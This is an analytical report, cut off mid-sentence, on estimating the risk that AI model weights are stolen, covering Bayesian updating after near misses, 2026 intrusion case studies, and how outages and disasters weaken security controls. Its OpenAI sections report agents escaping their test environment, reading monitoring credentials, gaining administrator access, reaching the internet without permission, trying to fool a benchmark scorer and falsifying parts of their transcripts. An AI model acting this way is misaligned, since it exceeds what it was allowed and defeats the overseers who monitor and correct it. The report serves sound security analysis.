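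A beta distribution expresses both a probability and how much confidence to place in it. Beta(2, 8) has an average of 0.2 and carries as much weight as a record of ten intruders, two of whom got through. Beta(1.07, 8.93) has an average of 0.107 and carries the same weight, since the two numbers can be fractions. Each new intruder who gets through adds one to the first number, and each one who fails adds one to the second.

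| Outcome of one new intrusion | Chance of reaching the systems | Chance of defeating the remaining layers | Chance of theft per foothold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.200 | 0.107 | 2.1% |
| Stopped before reaching the systems | 0.182 | 0.107 | 1.9% |
| Reached the systems, then stopped | 0.273 | 0.097 | 2.7% |
| Took the weights | 0.273 | 0.188 | 5.1% |

An intrusion stopped late raises the estimated chance of theft per foothold from 2.1% to 2.7%, even though the last layers held. With four serious attempts a year, the estimated yearly risk rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. The estimates rise because the developer expected only 20% of intruders to reach the last layers, so it learned more from this one getting that far than from seeing it stopped there, which it already expected for about 89% of intruders who reach them.

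Executives may resist this conclusion because they see a thwarted attack as proof that the defences work, though it would take many such attacks to prove that. If every new intruder reached the systems and then failed, the estimate would rise to about 3.3% after six intrusions, then fall, returning to 2.1% only after 30. By then the developer would think that most footholds lead to the weight-holding systems and that the last layers almost never fail, so it would be relying on those layers far more heavily than it intended.

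The size of the change depends on the prior, the estimate held before the new evidence. If the developer's figures counted for as much as 100 earlier intruders instead of ten, the same incident would raise the estimate only to 2.2%. No company can point to 100 intrusions relevant to weight theft, so a prior that barely moves would be hard to defend. The new estimate also holds only if the next intruder faces the same defences. Closing the path that the last one used should lower the estimate, though perhaps not by much if similar paths remain.

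A single incident can lower the estimated chance that the current intruder stole the weights while raising the estimate for the next intruder. The chance of theft by the intruder who reached the systems fell to 1.2%, so that intruder probably left with nothing. The next intruder is more dangerous than the developer thought. The estimate for that intruder stays at about 2.7%, because the remaining 1.2% chance hardly affects it.

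### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Several real intrusions in 2026 show how hard it can be to decide which state in the table fits an incident. The table's percentages are for the invented developer, so only the states apply to these intrusions.

In its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI states that the AI agents it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, so even a dwell time of one day would be too long against such an attacker.

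The agents also used a forged Hugging Face credential to download a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. This shows that they could move sizeable files past several sets of controls, but not that they could have moved a frontier model, because the invented developer's weights are about 2,700 times larger than that file.

ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes how Hugging Face noticed the attack with AI-based detection tools. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of its agents' role about a week after the breach.

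Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to the benchmark. The AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. On either account, they weren't looking for model weights, so how close they got to the weights is poor evidence of how close they could have got. An estimator shouldn't count the incident as a success for any defence the agents had no reason to attack.

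*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. That finding concerns sabotage. The risk of theft applies only to the private models, since anyone can download the public ones.

### OpenAI's own research computers

The part of the incident that matters more for weight theft happened inside OpenAI. On 19 July, agents took over parts of the company's research infrastructure, in a chain of events that OpenAI describes as separate from the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time, includes these events:

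- 12:03: A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity.
- 14:43: Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.
- 15:59: Agents gained full control of a machine underneath their test environment.
- 16:48: An agent created an administrator account.
- 17:37: Staff began stopping the tests.

The agents made most of their progress in the five hours and 34 minutes between the alert and the start of the shutdown. That is more than enough time to copy the invented developer's full file at 1 gigabit a second. For weight theft, dwell time has to be measured until somebody cuts the connection. Measuring only to the first alert would count this as a quick detection.

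The agents had a foothold. Whether they reached a later state in the table depends on whether any of those 956 secrets could open a system that held weights. OpenAI says that the activity didn't affect customer data, product functionality or availability, but this statement doesn't cover weights. By 23 July it had shut down work on the family of research models involved and locked down their weights, and it later began changing the encryption keys. These precautions would be sensible after either a theft or a near miss, so they don't show which occurred. On 29 July the company found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which suggests that a copy can easily be left out of an inventory.

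Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The staff on call traced the alert to the agents and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed a shared software service, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders rebuilt the service and blocked the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

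On 27 June, the staff on call apparently asked whether the activity was serious enough to stop the test. Precursor scoring would have had them estimate how likely the agents were to get further if the remaining controls failed at their usual rate. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Such signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, because a large company gets many alerts that lead nowhere. That is a good reason to score every foothold by a fixed rule before anyone knows how it will turn out.

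Expelling the agents was also harder than it looked. On 19 July, according to Axios, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential, which let it get in without repeating the original attack. An estimator who sets the chance of theft to zero once the first intruder has gone would miss this route.

The evidence about what the agents did is unusually good in some areas and thin in others. METR had about 1,300 full transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from its data. It found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR's public, independent investigation concentrated on 7–13 July and did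 not examine the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it leaves out the events most relevant to weight theft. OpenAI did hire outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

The testers who reached Anthropic's internal Slack through other companies' software in October 2026 were from Cathedral, a security startup. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff first spent a few days trying to break in themselves, and failed. Its AI agents then took less than 12 hours to find a way in. Besides Slack messages, they reached meeting transcripts and information about salaries and job offers.

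This was a foothold, and nothing published so far shows that Cathedral entered a system that holds weights. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not access source code or model weights, that Anthropic's own monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. If the monitoring flagged only some of what Cathedral did, Anthropic needed other evidence to reconstruct the rest.

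The two companies dispute how serious the breach was and whether Cathedral followed the rules of Anthropic's testing programme. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems. If Cathedral did leave things out, Anthropic has to base its conclusion about the weights on its logs rather than Cathedral's account. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings. He called them serious and thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed the Washington Post's report.

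In a case like this, the invented developer should not count the tester's choice to stop as a failure at the next step. An ordinary intruder who gains a foothold and goes no further does count as a failure, and lowers the estimated chance of theft per foothold from 2.1% to 1.9%. A tester who stops by choice shows only that a foothold was possible, so that estimate stays at 2.1%. If the developer's 0.5 chance of a foothold carries the weight of four earlier attempts, one more success raises it to 0.6, and the yearly risk of theft rises from 4.2% to about 5%.

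### The recording device at OpenAI

US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms. Вести.ru's *CNBC* (2026), a Russian summary of the American broadcaster's coverage, reports that he pleaded not guilty in November. The allegations below come from the prosecutors and OpenAI, and no court has tested them.

OpenAI found the device on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that the company dated its installation to around 28 September, and that staff found a second device in a bag on 5 October. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the criminal complaint places him near the room, which he had no authority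 to use, about six times in September. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

If the allegations are true, the device was in place for about two days, a very short dwell time by industry standards. But counting from its installation may be misleading, because an employee who turns against the company has usually had authorized access for months. An outsider starts at 1.1% in the state table, whereas an insider may already have permission to use systems that an outsider would have to break into. The right row for this case depends on what the engineer's job allowed him to reach.

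The charge concerns intercepting conversations, and a hidden microphone collects research ideas and plans rather than terabytes of weights. OpenAI said that "at this time" it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That is weaker than Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not access the weights, and it leaves room for later findings. Neither statement gives the likelihood that the company's logs would show a theft. That likelihood is especially hard to judge for an insider, because someone with legitimate access to the weights may leave the same records when stealing them as when working with them.

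### Which near misses become public

The NRC can score partial failures because nuclear plants have to report them. AI developers have much weaker reporting duties. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the legal researcher Mackenzie Arnold argues that the Hugging Face incident seemingly wouldn't have been reportable under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. If so, even an intrusion that almost reaches the weights may never enter a public record.

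The cases that become public are therefore a biased sample. Hugging Face announced its own breach, Cathedral had reasons to publicise its success, and the recording device led to an arrest. A developer that quietly expels a spy from its research network has no comparable reason to tell anyone. Outsiders can use the public cases to learn what intruders can do, but not to estimate what fraction of footholds lead to the systems that hold the weights. Only someone with the developers' own incident records could estimate that, and only if the records include intrusions that never reached those systems.

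## How outages and natural hazards change the defences

An intruder who gets further in has fewer steps left to complete, whereas an outage changes how hard the steps are. A power cut can make some steps harder, because the weights can't be read from a server without power, and others easier, because doors may not stay locked.

The effect of an outage depends heavily on whether each control blocks access when it loses power or its connection (fails secure) or allows it (fails open). STIGViewer (2021), a website that reproduces US defence department security settings, gives the rule that a router that fails must either stop forwarding traffic between networks or keep applying its security policies. If stopping would cut off an important service, the operator should install a spare router rather than let the first one fail open. ATO Pathways has the same rule for network switches, and gives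 the example of a firewall that blocks all traffic when part of it fails.

### Control by control

| Control | What can stop it | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Door locks | Power loss, fire alarm | Depends on the lock, but people must be able to get out |
| Cameras and intruder alarms | Power or network loss | Fail open: nobody sees or records an entry |
| Guards | Evacuation, blocked roads | Fail open unless the doors hold |
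| Logging | Network loss, full storage | Usually fails open: systems keep working without records |
| Login systems | Loss of the identity provider | Fail secure for new logins, often open for people already logged in |
| Key storage | Power or network loss | Usually fails secure: encrypted weights stay encrypted |
| Network filters | Power loss, faulty update | Depends on the device and its settings |

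Doors are the hardest case, because a lock that keeps thieves out could also trap people in a fire. Safety rules generally require that people can leave a building without a key or a working card reader. An electromagnetic lock holds a door shut only while it has power, so the door unlocks in a blackout. Lock makers call this "fail-safe", meaning safe for the people inside. In many buildings a fire alarm also releases the lock, so an attacker might open the door by setting off the alarm.

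But the safety rules are mainly about letting people out. For a room that holds weights, the better choice is a mechanical latch that can keep the door locked from the outside while a handle opens it from the inside. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also requires a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entry and exit of its protected rooms, but both doors may have to open at once in an evacuation. The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) counts door controls, intruder alarms and cameras among the systems that have to meet "often conflicting" demands for safety and security.

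Cameras and alarms need their own power to be useful in a blackout, but the usual rules barely cover this. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets baselines of controls that providers have to meet. Its *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)* lists 51 controls, none of which specifically requires backup power for locks or cameras. All three baselines shown (Classes B, C and D) do require emergency lighting on escape routes and an independent energy source for fire detection.

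Guards can work without electricity, but they have to leave a burning or flooded building. The SL5 draft follows US intelligence standards, which require someone to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if protected material is in locked containers and within five minutes if it is not. A response team may be unable to meet either limit after an earthquake has blocked the roads. If an operation needs approval from two people and only one can reach the site, the two-person rule fails secure as long as everybody waits, but fails open if a manager waives it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to consider the risks of two-person approval where safety requires an immediate response.

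Most computers keep working when they can't reach the system that collects their logs. They may store records locally for a while, then overwrite the oldest. An intruder active during the outage leaves fewer traces, so finding none afterwards is only weak evidence that the weights weren't stolen.

An identity provider checks users' identities for many other systems. When it stops working, new logins fail, which is secure, but people who have already logged in often stay connected until their sessions expire. The developer may also be unable to cancel a stolen account, so an intruder who got in before the outage can keep their access while staff are locked out.

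Key storage usually protects the weights but makes the outage longer. If a server restarts and can't reach the system that holds its decryption key, the weights on its disks remain unreadable. This gives engineers a reason to keep a spare key somewhere convenient. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* includes, in Class D only, a NIST control requiring that information remain available even if users lose their keys. Meeting this requirement normally means keeping spare keys, each of which an attacker could steal.

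Network filters differ most from one product to another. Some inspection devices contain a relay that joins the incoming and outgoing cables when the power fails, so traffic continues without inspection. That may be sensible for a hospital, but if the device that enforces the outbound limit on weights worked this way, a power fault could remove the limit and let an attacker copy the weights in hours instead of months. Encryption devices on the links between buildings can have the opposite problem, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question how to provide backups for those that block traffic when they fail.

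### Effects that lower the risk

When a server loses power, the unencrypted weights in its memory usually disappear within seconds, though chilling the chips can preserve them for minutes. After that, the site's only copies are on disks, where encryption should protect them. A thief who breaks in during the outage can still carry the disks away, but would also need the key to read the weights.

Backup power can remove this benefit. NIST's control on emergency power lets an organisation use its batteries either for an orderly shutdown or to keep the system running until long-term power takes over. Switching to generators keeps the weights readable in memory that a shutdown would have cleared, and the cameras and door controls may be on a circuit that the generators don't supply.

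An outage that cuts the network stops the slow transfers that an outbound limit is meant to force on attackers. An intruder halfway through a 185-day copy has to wait, and may lose access if the restart removes malware that existed only in memory. The developer loses this protection if it has a second connection. FedRAMP's *Contingency Planning (CP)* includes a control that requires alternate telecommunications services. This is good practice for keeping a service running, but attackers could also use the backup line to copy out the weights, so it needs the same outbound limit as the main one.

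A complete blackout is therefore probably safer for the weights than a partial one. The weights are most at risk when the servers and the outside connection still work, but logging has stopped and half the staff are away. Loss of cooling can create similar conditions, because the servers may run for a while before they overheat and staff may prop open doors to let the heat out.

If a blackout hits one of the invented developer's two sites, the other still holds readable weights. Staff there may be busy taking over the first site's customers, and both sites may rely on the same login system.

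### Effects that raise the risk

During an outage, people take shortcuts to restore the service, and most of these give someone more access than usual. Emergency accounts, including the "break glass" permissions that RAND warns about, are an example. The index of controls in myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* lists automated management of temporary and emergency accounts in the moderate and high baselines. In practice, this should mean that these accounts expire automatically.

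Staff may also bypass a filter that has failed or is blocking the repair. NIST's rules allow exceptions to traffic policy, but require the organisation to record why each one is needed and for how long, and to remove it when it is no longer needed. An engineer who opens a connection during a night-time outage may skip all of these steps.

The most serious shortcut is copying the weights in a hurry. If the surviving site needs a model that it doesn't already hold, the outbound limit slows the transfer as much as it would slow a theft. Staff then have to carry the file on an encrypted disk, as the SL5 draft requires, or raise the limit. NIST's guidance, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *System Backup*, allows staff to move backups to another site either electronically or by physical shipment.

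The developer can avoid the rush by keeping an encrypted copy at each site in advance. This adds a permanent copy to the inventory, but staff can protect it without a deadline. Testing the copy also creates some exposure. *CP-9 System Backup*, which reproduces NIST's discussion, suggests decrypting and transporting a random sample of backup files to check that they match the originals. For weights, the developer should do this check inside the protected site.

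Training runs create a similar problem, because engineers who expect the power to fail will want to save a checkpoint quickly, wherever there is room. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

After physical damage, people who don't normally have access may need to enter, including firefighters, electricians and equipment suppliers. Some may arrive before anyone can check who they are. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor, must be escorted at all times by someone who has it, and staff must log what the visitor does. A flood could bring in far more contractors than the site has escorts for. The developer would then have to slow the repairs or relax the rule.

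Crews also take damaged equipment away. A specialist may still be able to read a water-damaged disk, and staff can't erase a disk that won't start. NIST requires organisations to authorise and record components leaving a facility, but the records only help if someone keeps them during the flood. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends hardware-based encryption for stored weights. This works well for damaged disks if the developer set it up before the flood and doesn't store the key in the same cabinet as the disks.

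Fatigue makes these risks worse. Someone who has worked through the night is more likely to approve an unusual request, and an outage produces many of them. An attacker who phones the help desk claiming to be an engineer who can't log in will sound most convincing when real engineers are calling with the same problem.

### Why recovery can be more dangerous than the outage

When the power returns, the weights become readable before all the security controls are working again. Suppose the power comes back on Monday afternoon and the servers load the model within an hour. The log collector restarts on Tuesday, and staff remove the last emergency account on Friday. The defences stay degraded until Friday, even though the outage ended for customers on Monday, and an attacker could use most of that time.

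Theft is also harder to notice during recovery, because the work involves large transfers, new accounts and unfamiliar people that would normally be suspicious. Monitoring tools that look for unusual behaviour may raise hundreds of alerts, most of them for harmless activity. An accidental outage surprises attackers as much as it does the developer, but a long, public recovery gives them time to prepare and choose when to act.

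Recovery also often relies on powerful tools. Many servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart or repair the machine remotely even when its main system is down. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an attacker who compromises this management layer can spread across a whole cluster, and recommends isolating and hardening it. But engineers trying to restart thousands of servers have good reason to open up access to it.

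Companies also have a financial reason to finish quickly. According to the same analysis, the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. If a model earns millions of dollars a day, keeping it offline for another day to check the firewall is expensive.

The standard tests may not catch what the staff have missed. *Contingency Plan*, a template from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), has staff declare a system recovered once it passes validation, which consists of functionality or regression testing, concurrent processing and data validation. A system could pass all of these with its outbound limit switched off. NIST's contingency control does require plans to address full restoration "without deterioration of the controls originally planned and implemented", but it requires only "eventual" restoration and sets no deadline.

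The developer can reduce the risk of theft during recovery by deciding in advance the order in which to restore systems. It should bring back the login service, logging and the outbound limit first, test them, and only then release the key that lets servers load the weights. This makes the outage longer but keeps the weights encrypted during the most confused part of the recovery. The order would be harder to ignore if the key store automatically checked the other controls before releasing the key.

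### Cloudflare's outage, November 2025

The best-documented example of people bypassing a control to restore a service comes from outside AI, during a Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare speeds up websites and blocks malicious traffic, and it estimates that about 20% of websites use it. At around 11:30 UTC, it acknowledged a problem that had knocked many popular sites offline. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a news site on computer crime, reported that services came back and failed again for several hours.

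A change Cloudflare had made to a database's permissions, rather than an attack, caused the outage. The database then wrote duplicate entries into a file used to identify bots. The file doubled in size, beyond a limit in the software that read it, and spread to every machine in the network. The database rebuilt the file every five minutes, but only sometimes incorrectly, so the service kept recovering and failing.

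Many customers couldn't switch away, because Cloudflare's control portal was unreachable or because they also relied on the company for the address records that direct visitors to a site. Others sent visitors straight to their own servers. Aaron Turner, a faculty member at the security firm IANS Research, said several high-profile sites seemed to have chosen to bypass Cloudflare within a window of about eight hours. The outage was mostly a loss of service for sites that stayed, while those that left were online without Cloudflare's filters.

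The observed evidence is limited. Some customers bypassed the service, and one company that Turner works with saw a huge increase in log volume and was still working out how much of it was malicious. The eight-hour figure is also one expert's estimate, not a measurement across all customers.

Turner thought some criminal groups had probably noticed targets dropping their protection, since changes to address records are public, and might have launched new attacks. He worried that companies' own software was weak because Cloudflare had always stopped the common attacks before they arrived. He advised companies to check whether an intruder had got in and stayed after the filters returned. KrebsOnSecurity's report, published the next day, describes no confirmed break-in.

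The case is evidence that at least some organisations will give up a security control for hours to stay online during an outage. It is much weaker evidence of how often attackers take advantage. Cloudflare's filters also mainly block incoming attacks, so bypassing them would make it easier for attackers to gain a foothold but would not necessarily help them send the weights out.

Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested questions that an AI developer could reuse after any outage. She would ask which protections people turned off and for how long, who approved emergency routing changes, whether staff moved work to personal devices or opened new accounts "just for now", and whether anyone has a plan to undo the changes. The developer can use the answers to tell when its defences were fully back in place.

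### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centres, March 2026

Physical damage creates different problems. On 2 March 2026, Amazon's cloud division said that drones had directly struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged after a drone landed nearby. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) attributes the strikes to Iran. The attacks caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and in some cases firefighting caused water damage.

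Amazon advised customers using its servers in the Middle East to move to other regions and direct traffic away from the UAE and Bahrain. By late the next day, it reported progress at the Emirati sites. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quotes Amazon as expecting recovery "to be prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved".

Chan mentions no exposure of customers' data and no statement from Amazon ruling it out. The lack of any reported exposure is some evidence that nothing dramatic happened, such as looters carrying off servers. It is weaker evidence that no single disk went missing, because Amazon might take weeks to notice the loss in a damaged building.

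The disruption seems to have been local and limited. Amazon divides each region into at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that other data centres can take over when one fails. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, said that losing one data centre would be relatively unimportant, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. A war can damage several at once, and customers then have to move their work further away and more quickly.

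A developer with weights in one of those buildings would have faced several of these risks at once. The walls might have been open and the disks wet while the model was being moved to another country. Chan notes that Amazon's guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders, not to withstand missiles. A state might also go as far as causing an outage to steal the weights, so the estimate shouldn't assume that outages and attacks coincide only by chance.

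### A fire that the alarm missed

No public case connects a fire, flood or earthquake to the theft of model weights, but a fire at a NASA research facility shows how a failed control can go unnoticed. According to the *Control Systems SRG*, the US defence department's guidance on securing industrial controls, a security patch stopped the monitoring equipment in a large engineering oven. The resulting fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The restart after the patch had also interfered with the alarm, so nobody discovered the fire for three and a half hours.

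One routine update had disabled both the facility's monitoring and its alarm, a common-cause failure. In the control room, a broken alarm can look the same as a working alarm that has not been triggered. Although the facility was not a data centre and the loss was unrelated to theft, the same problem can arise when a log collector restarts after an outage but records nothing. A developer can check for this by deliberately triggering each alarm after a restart.

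### What the standards require

Most of these rules come from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue on which the FedRAMP baselines and both RAND's SL3 framework and the SL5 draft build. Its controls for outages differ in what they protect and in how many organisations have to adopt them:

| Control | What it requires | Included in |
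|---|---|---|
| Fail secure, SC-7(18) | A failed boundary device must not leave systems in an unsecure state | FedRAMP Classes C and D |
| Fail in known state, SC-24 | Named components must fail into a state chosen in advance | NIST's high baseline |
| Safe mode, CP-12 | Systems must restrict what they do when set conditions arise | No FedRAMP baseline |
| Alternative security mechanisms, CP-13 | A substitute must take over when the main control is unavailable | No FedRAMP baseline |
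| Alternate storage and processing sites, CP-6 and CP-7 | The second site must have controls equivalent to the first | FedRAMP Classes C and D |
| Protected backups, CP-9 | The organisation must keep backups confidential, intact and available | FedRAMP Classes B, C and D |
| Encrypted backups, CP-9(8) | Encryption must protect chosen backups | FedRAMP Classes C and D |

Of the first two controls, fail secure applies only to devices at a network's boundary, such as routers and firewalls, while fail in known state can apply to any component the organisation names. Tenable's *Fail Secure*, which gives an older version of NIST's explanation, adds that a boundary device's failure must not permit unauthorised releases of information, which is the part that matters for weights. STIGViewer's *Fail in Known State* gives NIST's reasons for the second control, which include protecting confidentiality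 and preventing injury. The organisation fills in the details, so a developer could specify that exits open from the inside, outbound connections close and the key store locks.

Alternative security mechanisms would help most during the degraded period because they replace a control that has stopped working. For example, a guard with a printed list could stand in for a card reader. A cloud provider can meet any of the three FedRAMP baselines without alternative security mechanisms or safe mode, so customers who want either for their weights have to ask for it separately.

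The requirement for equivalent controls at an alternate site is valuable because it rules out moving the weights to a less secure building. NIST also wants the second site to be far enough away to escape the same hazard. FedRAMP acknowledges in its guidance that distance matters less against a cyberattack. An attacker with one stolen administrator password could break into both of the invented developer's sites, even if they were on different continents.

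The SL5 draft has no contingency-planning section. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a partial overlay, a set of additions to NIST's catalogue. It covers ten families of controls that take years to prepare, but they don't suggest that developers can ignore the rest. They expect to build the full version on a US defence standard that incorporates FedRAMP's high baseline, which would add alternate sites and encrypted backups, but safe mode and alternative security mechanisms would have to come from elsewhere. The draft also leaves open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several protected areas share.

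RAND's published summary of its SL3 framework doesn't mention outages, so a developer can't assume from an SL3 rating that its defences will hold during a flood. The developer should check which of the contingency controls are included in the framework's 262 controls, and add any that are missing before relying on the rating in an estimate that includes outages.

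## Putting a number on theft during an outage

An accidental outage ends in theft only if it weakens a control that protects the weights, an attacker is in a position to take advantage, and the attacker finishes before staff restore the control. The yearly risk is the product of three numbers:

*R* = *f* × *a* × *t*

Here *f* is the number of outages a year that weaken security, *a* is the chance that an attacker is in place when one begins, and *t* is the chance that this attacker then steals the weights. If security stays weak for longer, *t* rises because the attacker has more time to work. If it stays weak for weeks, new attackers may also get in, and the estimate has to include them.

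### How often data centres fail

*Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that half of the data centre operators in the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey had an outage with a real impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. If outages occur at random and at the same rate for every operator, a 50% chance of at least one in three years means about 0.23 outages per operator a year. About one operator in 20 had a serious or severe outage in those three years, or roughly 0.017 per operator a year.

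A second Uptime survey, from early 2026, asked about any interruption to IT services, including those that began outside the data centre. Nearly one in five respondents reported none in three years, which implies about 0.55 interruptions a year by the same arithmetic.

The example assumes that the invented developer has 0.5 outages a year that weaken security. That is towards the high end, because many interruptions never affect a security control. However, the developer has two sites, and a survey of outages might miss failures that customers don't notice, such as a broken log collector, even though they weaken security. AI sites may also fail more often than others. Donnellan and colleagues say that the failure rates of AI sites are not yet well understood, and that some large training sites were built quickly, with designs like those of cryptocurrency mines and relatively little resilience.

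On-site power problems caused 45% of the operators' most recent outages with a real impact, down from 54% a year earlier. The parts that usually fail are the batteries that bridge a gap in supply, the switches that move the load to another source, and the generators. Human error contributed at least slightly in 92% of cases, most often because staff didn't follow procedures. This is worrying for security because a safe recovery depends on staff following procedures when they are tired and in a hurry.

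### How long outages last

Of the publicly reported outages in Uptime's records, 55% ended within 12 hours. The share lasting more than 48 hours has risen for two years in a row, partly because more outages involve damaged cables. Public reports mostly cover large outages, so the typical outage is probably shorter. But these durations are measured only until service returns, and security may take days longer to recover. The three days assumed for the invented developer are a judgement about the full time until security recovers.

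Grid failures should be considered separately, because a data centre with working generators should keep running through them. *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), reports that American customers lost power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, over 1.5 interruptions. Excluding hurricanes and other major events, the average is usually about two hours a year. In 2024, customers in South Carolina averaged nearly 53 hours without power, while those in Arizona averaged less than two.

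Large data centres often connect to high-voltage lines, so nuclear plants may be a better comparison than homes. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, found that an operating US reactor lost its outside power about 0.024 times a year between 2009 and 2023, or once in 42 years. They also fitted curves to the recovery times since 1997:

| | Grid faults | Weather |
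|---|---|---|
| Median time to recover | 1.4 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Average time to recover | 3.6 hours | 44 hours |
| Chance of lasting over 24 hours | 1.9% | 25% |

The average power cut caused by weather lasts seven times as long as the median one because a few last for many days. An estimate based on the typical power cut would therefore miss those long enough to use up the backup fuel and exhaust the staff.

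### Hazard curves and fragility curves

Three years of survey answers contain too few floods and earthquakes to show how often they disable a site, so engineers combine two curves. A hazard curve gives the average number of times a year that a hazard exceeds each level of severity at a particular place. A fragility curve gives the chance that a piece of equipment fails at each level. *Vulnerability Modeling for the Adaptation of Physical Systems to Climate Change Extremes* (2026) distinguishes fragility curves from vulnerability curves, which give the expected amount of damage. For estimating theft, the chance of failure is usually more useful than the amount of damage.

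Bor, Oughton and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network*, use a standard formula for fragility:

*P*(failure at severity *h*) = Φ[ln(*h*/*θ*) / *β*]

*θ* is the severity at which half of such equipment fails, and *β* sets how gradually the chance of failure rises around that point. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. For extensive flood damage to a large substation, *θ* is 1.5 metres of water and *β* is 0.4. For an earthquake, the strength of the shaking replaces water depth.

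Suppose that such a substation supplies one of the invented developer's sites. The flood frequencies below are illustrative, and the chances of damage come from the formula at depths of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.5 metres:

| Depth of water | Floods a year | Chance of extensive damage | Damaging floods a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 metre | 0.010 | 4% | 0.0004 |
| 1–2 metres | 0.008 | 50% | 0.0040 |
| Over 2 metres | 0.002 | 90% | 0.0018 |

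The total is about 0.0062 damaging floods a year, or one every 160 years. Almost two-thirds of the risk comes from floods of 1–2 metres, which are deep enough to do damage but still fairly common.

Bor and colleagues examined only one severity for most hazards, such as the flood expected once in 100 years. One severity is enough to compare hazards, but calculating a yearly failure rate requires the whole hazard curve. They also found no standard fragility curves for wildfire, lightning or landslides, and describe their own curves as order-of-magnitude estimates.

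An assessor should draw separate curves for the security controls and the servers. If the cabinet that runs the door locks is in the basement and the servers are upstairs, one metre of water might disable the locks and leave the weights readable. Three metres might cut the power to everything. The risk of theft could therefore be highest at intermediate depths, even though the deepest flood does the most damage.

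In this example, floods add little to the yearly risk. If a damaging flood left the controls weak for two months, there would be about a 39% chance that an intruder was inside at some point during that time. Even if that intruder had a 50% chance of taking the weights, floods would add only about 0.1% a year. Routine faults matter more because they are about 80 times as common.

### The accidental case

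The invented developer can expect two footholds a year. If each lasts 30 days, an average of 0.16 intruders are inside at any moment (2 × 30/365). Because footholds sometimes overlap, the chance that at least one intruder is inside when an outage begins is slightly lower, about 15%.

An intruder with a foothold ordinarily has a 2.1% chance of stealing the weights. Here the chance during a degraded period is 9%. The following illustrative changes would produce that figure, if the chance of capturing the shared administrator account stays at 5%:

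| Step | Normal operation | Degraded period |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the weight-holding systems | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Read the weights unencrypted | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Get them out | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The two remaining layers then fail together 22% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.45 × 0.4), and 0.4 × 0.22 is about 9%. No single step changes dramatically, but the intruder does better at all three, and the improvements multiply.

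The yearly risk from accidental outages is therefore:

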